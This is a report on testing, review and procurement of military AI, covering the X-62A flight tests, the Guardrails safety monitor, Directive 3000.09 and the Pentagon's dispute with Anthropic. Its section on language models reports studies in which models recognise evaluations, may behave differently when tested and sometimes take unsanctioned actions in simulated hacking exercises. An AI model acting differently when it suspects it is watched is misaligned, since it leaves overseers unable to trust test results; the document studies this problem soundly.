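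Repeated testing also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a team trains ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and puts each through 300 new trials. The chance that at least one version will have no failures is about 40 percent. If the team deploys that version and reports only its result, the evidence looks much stronger than it is. The team can avoid this by running the chosen version through a final set of trials that played no part in the choice, but each set can serve this purpose only once.

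### The X-62A

The best public example of testing AI in a real combat aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. After the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School used it to take dogfighting agents from simulation to real flight. Kohler (2024) writes in the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that machine learning had historically been prohibited in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

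The team flew AI agents against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, less than a year after installing the first agents. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. During those passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That is close for real jets, but some simulated F-16s in 2020 had come within 100 feet of a collision. The flights therefore provide little evidence about what the agents would do at the distances where their tactics had seemed most reckless.

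Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* describes how the software trained in a simulator and then flew, and how the flight data went back into the simulator for more training. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another on board in minutes.

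The 21 flights were an impressive engineering achievement, but they are weak statistical evidence that the AI is reliable. Even 21 clean trials of one unchanging system would show only that its failure rate was likely about 13 percent or less, and this system kept changing. Confidence in the aircraft's safety came instead from protections that didn't depend on the AI.

Safety pilots flew aboard and could disengage the AI at any time, though Kohler reports that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had automatic safety trips, which cut off experimental software when a flight exceeded set limits. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team did not change these trips while letting "completely unproven robots" fly, so the risk in every test was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". Keeping the trips the same also let the team change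 the AI quickly.

### Safety monitors in flight

A later experiment on the same aircraft used a run-time safety monitor, a more flexible version of the separate code that blocks forbidden commands. If the monitor works, testers can concentrate on this much smaller program instead of having to prove that a complicated learned model will behave well in every situation.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails. It uses a simplified model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if it took over now and flew a backup manoeuvre, such as turning away from a boundary. While that manoeuvre would leave plenty of room, the pilot's commands pass through untouched. As the room shrinks, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup:

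command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

Here *λ* runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards the boundary, the backup commands 20 degrees a second away from it, and *λ* is 0.75. The pilot's command then contributes 10 degrees a second towards the boundary and the backup's contributes 15 away from it, so the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees a second.

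In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew in place of an AI, with instructions to try to break the limits. In one test, he tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, and failed both times. In others, he flew straight at a geofence, sometimes while diving towards the altitude floor.

The measured g-force overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, as control shifted quickly between him and the backup. Neither problem was dangerous, and a margin inside the g-limit would fix the first. But the overshoot shows, on a small scale, that simulation can differ from reality even in a program meant to guarantee safety. Singletary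 and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the choice of model.

The main evidence for Guardrails is a mathematical proof, and the flights checked whether its assumptions held well enough in a real aircraft. As with the dogfights, the count of clean tests is secondary, since fourteen clean trials would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 19 percent. Engineers can write such a proof for altitude and position because they can write down the physics, but they can't do the same for telling a troop carrier from an ambulance.

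The X-62A programme also left out much of what makes war hard to test for. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it didn't include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. There is only one X-62A, and using it takes too much money and time to suit plans for more than a thousand uncrewed combat jets. Those jets also won't have a safety pilot aboard.

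### Language models

Unlike a drone's classifier, most deployed language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a sound answer one time and a poor one the next. A model that fails a particular scenario one time in ten will pass a single test of it 90 percent of the time. To support a claim that the failure rate on that scenario is below 10 percent, testers need about 30 runs without a failure, so testing a hundred scenarios would take about 3,000 runs.

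Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Whether a picture contains a tank has a definite answer, but two experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan for attacking a bridge is sound. Human graders are slow, and a second language model used as a grader makes its own mistakes. If graders catch only 80 percent of bad plans, 300 answers with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. The more serious risk is that all the graders miss the same kind of bad plan.

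A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran eight recent models through simulated hacking exercises to see whether the models would stay within their instructions. The researchers also read each model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before acting, for signs that it had recognised the test.

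In just 2 percent of runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. Anthropic's newer models were much more aware that they were being tested, and they took fewer unsanctioned actions, or none. The researchers can't tell how much of this difference comes from better behavior and how much from being better at recognizing tests.

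A model that recognizes a test can also appear more dangerous than it is, because it may do things in a setting it believes is fake that it wouldn't do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that these findings come only from cybersecurity exercises and rely on the models' own statements, which are hard to verify.

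Developers see the same trend in their own tests. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because a buyer who knows only the 43 percent figure can't adjust a test score for the effect of that awareness.

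An army would have particular trouble hiding tests from a model, because exercises have invented countries, tidy reports and simulated casualties. A planning model that recommended no attacks near hospitals in an exercise might have done so because it detected the exercise, and staff would then learn little about what it would recommend in a war. Testers can replay archived operations with the real names and messy reports left in. They can also run each scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the score from the more obvious version is unreliable, but they may also match because the model detected the test both times.

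### The Pentagon's testing capacity

Testing takes skilled people, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them overseeing operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*.

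GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The part that covers land warfare went from 19 posts to 5. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors.

The changes streamlined some of the office's work. But staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using the middle tier, a faster purchasing route. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on every route, but that requirement is weaker if nobody has time to check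 that it is met.

The budget may shrink further. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027 in its budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), two thirds less than the $336.1 million that Congress enacted for 2026. But the request for all research, development and testing rises from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion.

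The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write testing criteria into law and give the office the added duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, the Arms Control Association reports. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially valuable for regression tests, since testers could repeat the conditions of each recorded failure on the next version.

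NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until autumn 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate", so outside researchers may never see some of them. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but somebody still has to run the tests. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". The memorandum also asks for a computing resources plan that includes an AI test range, subject to funding from Congress.

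### Fielding first and testing in use

Hegseth argued for the cuts by saying that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The more general case for speed is stronger. Delay also harms people, because a drone that arrives a year late protects nobody during that year. In a war like Ukraine's, where both sides keep changing their jamming and camouflage, the results of a long test may be out of date by the time it ends. Use at the front also exposes weapons to the real weather, civilians and enemies that test ranges lack.

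The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) makes a more moderate version of this case. It recommends revising test measures during a programme, because a good technical score may not correspond to good performance in the field. It also wants safety rules for tests to reflect the lower risk to life from a crash with nobody aboard. The X-62A programme, which went from installation to dogfights in under a year without hurting anyone, seems to support the general idea.

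Former senior defence officials warned that cuts to the US Defense Department's test enterprise could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported their warning in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. An outside tester has less reason to explain away a failure than a programme's own staff, who want their weapon to succeed, or the contractor, who wants to sell it.

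Learning from use also has a practical problem, because it depends on failures being visible and doing little harm. Engineers can learn safely from a drone that loses its link and lands in a field. If a drone destroys a farmer's lorry and nobody checks afterwards what it hit, they may learn nothing. The X-62A could improve quickly because its engineers knew what a safe flight looked like and had other means of preventing an unsafe one. When the task is choosing targets, an army often has neither a clear picture of a correct choice nor another means of preventing a wrong one.

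A compromise is to run the system in shadow mode, where it does its job in real conditions but can't act. The drone flies over the front without a warhead and records what it would have attacked, or the language model drafts a target list that staff compare with their own but don't use. If each flight meets 20 lookalikes, 15 flights give 300 encounters and 300 flights give 6,000, though encounters on the same flight aren't independent, so each adds less evidence. Somebody then has to establish what each vehicle was, which is slow work that a shrinking test office will struggle to check.

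Shadow flights can't show how the enemy will respond, because nobody builds decoys to fool a drone that has never attacked. The first armed missions would therefore still be partly a test. An army could limit those missions to a small area with few civilian vehicles and enlarge the area only as the number of encounters without errors grows. It would restart the count whenever engineers retrain the model.

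## Weapons reviews and certification

Several people usually share the decision about whether the tank-hunting drone's test results are good enough for an army to use it. Lawyers check whether the army could use the drone lawfully, and airworthiness engineers check whether it can fly without endangering people. In the United States, a small group of senior officials also decides whether it allows enough human judgment.

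### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires approval from three officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and from three before it is fielded. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both decisions. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Any one of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

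| What they verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its displays and the crew's training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
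| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Results are in, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct it |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Time, area and non-targets can still come up before fielding, through the test results and the legal review. But the second list doesn't require officials to check whether limits promised on paper still hold after several years of development.

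By the time of the first decision, the team may already have chosen its target list and collected much of its training data. This is because formal development starts at a purchasing milestone called Milestone B in a major programme, and after a preliminary design review in other programmes. Fielding includes any operational use, so an army can't avoid the second review by calling the drone a prototype.

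The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from both reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an example. These weapons may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
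- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

Weapons exempt from senior approval still need testing, a legal review and ordinary purchasing approval. Commanders can't apply an exemption to a use it doesn't cover. For example, a unit with a gun exempted for shooting down drones over its base would need senior approval before letting it select lorries on a nearby road as targets.

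Much therefore depends on how a programme classifies its own weapon. The directive calls for a written record of why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A working group from the Pentagon's policy, research, purchasing, testing and legal offices can advise on this, but only if the armed service or agency asks. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was essentially to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials.

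In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A weapon that receives a waiver must still undergo testing and a separate legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, but credited the revised directive with adding design limits and review requirements.

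Congress has since made waivers harder to hide. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace this change through the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress could also require an update when a waiver runs past that duration. Without such updates, an emergency waiver meant to be short could last for years and attract little attention.

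### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, so a lawyer should review it long before it is finished. Each state chooses its own procedure. No outside body checks the result, and states don't have to publish it. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires a review of modifications as well as purchases.

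A reviewing lawyer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. For a rifle, the answers hardly depend on where soldiers use it, but whether they can direct the drone at a specific objective depends on the model, its threshold and the number of tractors nearby. The lawyer therefore needs error rates for each kind of terrain, as well as a description of the warhead and the planned use.

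The most useful legal review would probably approve the drone only under stated conditions, such as one version of the model, open country, and no busy roads in the search area. A commander could see from these conditions what the lawyer had assumed and when the approval had lapsed, which a plain "lawful" wouldn't show. Even a careful review covers only the use that the army expects. It can't establish that a particular strike next year will be proportionate, so the commander still has to judge that.

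A headquarters program that recommends targets is harder to classify. It is arguably a means or method of warfare if commanders build their attacks around its lists, but a state could treat it as office software and skip legal review. Article 36 provides a stronger basis for reviewing it than Directive 3000.09 does, because the article covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons.

### Britain's approval process

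Britain's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to defence AI generally, so it covers headquarters software as well as drones. Senior officers responsible for AI in each main defence organisation oversee compliance. Project teams assess ethical risks and refer riskier projects to more senior people. The teams' evidence includes the provenance of the data, test results and an argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

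The policy applies in addition to the older checks. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the Article 36 review, and the Military Aviation Authority regulates airworthiness. An update to the drone's model could therefore need attention from three groups, which may disagree on whether it is significant.

The British approach covers more systems than the US senior review but gives officials more room for interpretation. A British project can go ahead even if it does not yet meet JSP 936, whereas a Pentagon official must verify a fixed list of items before signing.

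### Airworthiness and learned software

An airworthiness certificate is narrower than either review. It concerns danger to the crew, other aircraft and people below, not the choice of targets, so a drone that attacks ambulances could still be airworthy.

In the US Air Force, a technical airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe to fly. Engineers submit analyses of the structure, engines and controls, along with evidence about the software. Much of the approach to software comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate that rate through test flights, because doing so would take about three billion hours without a failure. Certifiers therefore rely heavily on evidence of how engineers built the software.

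Under DO-178C, the main civil standard for aircraft software, engineers are expected to connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the requirement is that the aircraft must pull up if it is below 500 feet and descending. For the most critical software, testers must show that height and descent can each change the result while the other stays the same. They must also show that their tests have run every part of the code, so that no forgotten instruction is left to cause a fault.

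Learned software can pass code coverage checks without becoming much safer. A classifier's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the same lines run for every picture. A test with one photograph might run nearly all of them without showing whether the classifier can recognize an ambulance. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement such as "do not attack ambulances" to a particular weight.

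A trained classifier with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. It is hard to certify because two nearly identical pictures can get different answers, and there is no written rule a certifier could use to find where the answer changes.

One way around the problem is to add a run-time safety monitor such as Guardrails, so that certifiers can concentrate on the monitor instead of the learned model. This approach works for enforcing limits on height and position but not for choosing targets.

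### The draft aviation standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint effort in 2019 to fill the gap. Their document, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft in 2025, well behind schedule. It concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service, so an aircraft that kept learning in flight would need a different approach.

The draft treats data as part of the design. Engineers write requirements for the data, much as they would for code, and then show that the examples are accurate, complete enough and representative. They keep the test data separate from the training data. After training, they freeze the model, implement it as ordinary software and check that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. Conventional standards cover this last stage.

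It also requires engineers to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, known as its operational design domain. For the drone's camera, these might include height, visibility, temperature and the angle of the sun. The data has to cover ordinary conditions, the edge of each range and combinations of extremes, such as thick haze at low sun.

The number of pictures needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. If engineers divide each of those four conditions into five bands, there are 625 combinations (5⁴), and 20 pictures of each makes 12,500. Adding ground cover and camera angle, also in five bands each, raises the total to 312,500. Engineers can leave out impossible combinations and merge similar ones, but each omission is a judgement that a certifier has to examine.

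This would be a real improvement on counting lines of code. It suits aviation better than targeting, though, because runways aren't usually disguised. An enemy can create a condition that nobody put on the list, such as a new kind of cage on a tank's roof. The drone would then be outside the conditions its data covered, even if the height, haze and sunlight were all within range.

### Which changes should reopen a decision

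Directive 3000.09 requires another senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved, and the difference takes the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Officials will therefore review a weapon again less often if their first approval was broad. If they approved a drone for "armoured vehicles in open country", the army could add a new type of troop carrier to the drone's targets and move it from desert to farmland without another review. If they approved it for two models of tank in one desert, either change would probably require a new review.

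Moving a drone to a new region deserves attention even if its code stays the same. If farmland has ten times as many civilian lookalikes per square kilometre as the desert, a drone moved from desert to farmland can be expected to make ten times as many wrongful attacks, given the same search area and error rate.

A new target class should usually reopen the legal review too. Lawyers who approved attacks on tanks haven't considered lorries, which civilians also drive.

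Retraining is the hardest case. The directive doesn't make clear whether new weights count as a changed algorithm when the engineers' method stays the same. If every weekly update needed six senior approvals, the drone couldn't keep up with changes in enemy camouflage, and the directive requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. But without any approvals, small changes could add up. If each update made the drone 5 percent more likely to attack an ambulance than the previous version, no single change would look substantial, but after 20 updates the risk would be about 2.65 times as high (1.05²⁰).

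Officials could avoid both problems by approving a plan for updates in advance. The plan would list what engineers may change, which tests each version must pass and the maximum error rate. Testers would compare each version with the one officials approved, as well as with the previous version. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans, called "predetermined change control plans", for medical devices that use AI. For weapons, the plan would also need an expiry date, because an enemy can make its tests obsolete.

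A new base model, the general-purpose model a developer builds on, should almost always count as a new system. It may score better on average than the old model and still fail where the old one succeeded, so the earlier test results are weak evidence of how it will perform. For now this mostly concerns planning tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon. Replacing the base model of a stand-alone planning tool wouldn't normally trigger a senior review, because those tools usually fall outside the directive.

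### A real check or a formality

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the senior review is, because the Pentagon won't disclose which weapons have been through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* recounts months of unanswered questions in 2023. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason, though one said the new process had started.

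Officials had been more open in March 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, more than six years after the first directive. The requirement may have been strict enough to discourage the armed services from building weapons that needed review, or easy enough to avoid that they fitted their weapons into the exempt classes.

The 2023 revision produced a similar disagreement. Experts told Breaking Defense that it had turned a vague process into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". A clear procedure can still be strict, since it also makes a refusal easier to justify. But all the members of the working group are government employees or serving military personnel, and the signatories belong to a department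 that wants more autonomous weapons.

The best evidence would be a list of weapons that officials refused or sent back for changes. Publishing only the yearly numbers of requests, refusals and conditions would reveal little to an enemy but still show whether the reviewers ever object. Congress receives reports on approvals and deployments, so even its committees may learn little about refusals.

Some evidence suggests that Pentagon programmes treat the wider rules loosely. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by GAO. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely adhere to the department's guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition and ways to see through camouflage. This matters for senior review because the signatories must verify, among other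 things, that a weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles. It doesn't prove that a weapon passed that review when it should have failed.

There is political pressure to approve weapons faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November memo from Hegseth aims to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would already be exempt from senior review if they defended bases under supervision, so that review probably doesn't cause most of the delay.

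### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum requires the Pentagon to issue an update but not to publish it. Under the 2024 act, the defence committees should get a briefing within 30 days of any change, so members of Congress may know about a new version before the public does.

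The White House gave few instructions for the update. It must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum doesn't mention the senior review, so the Pentagon could keep, shorten or replace it and claim to have complied. The Pentagon is unlikely to add an outside check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command rather than with an external regulator.

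Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable. In his letter, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to deaths among US troops, allies and civilians, and that a host country might then withdraw permission for US bases or flights. He added that this gives an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon.

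Horowitz is less worried. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability, and that his team drafted the 2023 text so that it could adapt to new technology. His first point is fair for failures that endanger a weapon's own users, but weaker for failures they don't see. A drone that destroys most of the tanks it meets may seem reliable to its unit even if it sometimes attacks an ambulance.

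The Pentagon's public statements don't help much in predicting the update. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text doesn't require a human in the loop in the usual sense, since it sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved.

The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months, which is a good argument for reviewing it this often. The drawback is that a weapon could pass its first senior review under one set of criteria and face different criteria at its second several years later.

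### The Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would write the review process into law and specify prohibited uses, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). A future defence secretary couldn't then abolish the process by rewriting a directive. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

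Two of its technical requirements would be hard to meet. The first is a fail-safe that enables manual control, which won't work on the tank-hunting drone once the enemy jams its link. If the law required manual control at all times, it would rule out the drones armies most want, but if it only required the equipment to be on board, nobody could control a drone that had lost contact.

The second is a record of the data and logic behind each target selection. A drone can save the picture, the score, the threshold and the version of its model, but the model doesn't produce a reason that a person would recognise. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its records unless it has already transmitted them. Partial records would still help investigators, and the bill's repository of failures and near misses could show that several units had reported the same mistake, which would be a good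 reason to reopen an approval.

Basumallik and colleagues found that the draft uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in several places but doesn't directly address the existing waiver process. Small Wars Journal reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the directive into law and block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The claim that it would block their removal seems too strong, since the directive already allows weapons that attack without a person approving each target.

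The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, with Kelly voting against it over other matters. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats kept the committee's bill off the floor because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in defence spending. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's lighter text would allow a year for updating the directive, require procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and could terminate each use of force, and extend the directive to mission planning.

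Negotiators then tried to merge the two bills. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text, but the House introduced a different version within hours. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's report that the compromise appeared to have collapsed and that nobody knew how the chambers would reconcile their bills. As of 9 December, the senior review was still based only on Pentagon policy, which the defence secretary was already under orders to rewrite.

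## Procurement contracts and control of the model

A senior official's approval covers one version of a weapon's software, but the company that wrote the software may have another version ready within weeks. The contract an army signed for the first version largely determines whether the army can inspect the new one, refuse it or make its own.

In 2006, Congress's auditors reported that the US Air Force lacked the rights to technical data it needed to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots, and that some suppliers had declined to provide the data. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, uses this history to explain a guide to intellectual property in AI systems that the Pentagon published in August 2025. The guide refers to retraining nine times in fifteen pages but doesn't settle whether the military, the developer or a rival contractor would do it. Trope thinks the parties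 should agree on this before anything else. In his example, the military buys a model for aerial reconnaissance and retrains it to pick targets for an armed drone, a use the developer may have thought the contract prohibited.

### What an army needs after the sale

The table compares the tank-hunting drone, built to order for one army, with a commercial language model that the same army adapts for planning. Actual contracts vary.

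| What the army needs | Drone built to order | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the training data | The army can demand them, and may have supplied the images | The developer usually keeps most of them secret |
| Access for testing | The army can test the drone and examine its model | The army can test the model's answers, but often can't examine its weights |
| Notice of new versions | Updates can follow the army's schedule | The developer releases models for its whole market |
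| The right to retrain | Available at a price | Often limited to fine-tuning on the developer's terms |
| Logs | The army specifies what the drone records | Whoever runs the computers may hold them |
| Ownership of data from operations | The maker may want the video to improve its products | The developer may want the army's questions and the model's answers |
| Power to refuse or reverse an update | The army keeps the old version and reinstalls it | The developer may retire the old version unless the army holds a copy |

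Permission to retrain a drone's model is of little use by itself. Engineers also need the model's weights, the training software and the earlier training images, without which retraining could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model had already learned. A right to reverse an update is also of little use if the old model no longer runs on the drone's new computer.

Ownership of operational data affects who can build the next version of a model. If a drone's maker owns the video from every flight, the army may need the maker's permission to give that video to a competitor. The Pentagon's guide lists sharing such data with other contractors as a possible objective, along with avoiding "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier.

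Many companies sell AI as a service, keeping the model on computers they control while customers send it questions. Trope points out that the government may then be unable to do anything to the model directly. The army avoids the cost of running the model, but the developer could change it overnight, and the army might notice only when the model's answers changed.

### Who sets a commercial model's objectives

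A commercial model already has objectives when a military starts using it, because its developer has trained it to be helpful, to treat some subjects with caution and to refuse certain requests. The developer also attaches a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the model.

An integrator, often a defence contractor, then builds a product around the model. It writes the standing instructions and chooses which databases the model can search and which tools it can operate. If the integrator adds a tool that sends coordinates to a drone, a model that used to write reports becomes part of an attack without any change to its weights. The military gives its orders last, and the model's response to them depends on what the developer and integrator have already done.

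The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the safeguards on two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy, so the policy limits customers only by contract.

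Removing a contractual limit doesn't retrain the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it used the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. An agency that wants a model to do everything the law allows may therefore need different training or safeguards as well as a different contract.

### The Anthropic dispute

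US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial models. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

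Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the Pentagon's own rules, because using the model in an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review under Directive 3000.09 could be lawful. The new clause wouldn't keep those rules in place, since the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without changing the law.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon this and wrote that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the military ran its operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law hadn't been written to address what AI made possible. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

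The Pentagon's main argument was about who had authority over military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the company's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call would be a serious problem for a commander under missile attack. Michael also complained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

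Both arguments have merit. A developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and the Pentagon had no obvious way to learn this except by listening to the developer or running its own tests. But an elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. The two sides could have ended their relationship over this disagreement without going to court.

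They met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He said he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

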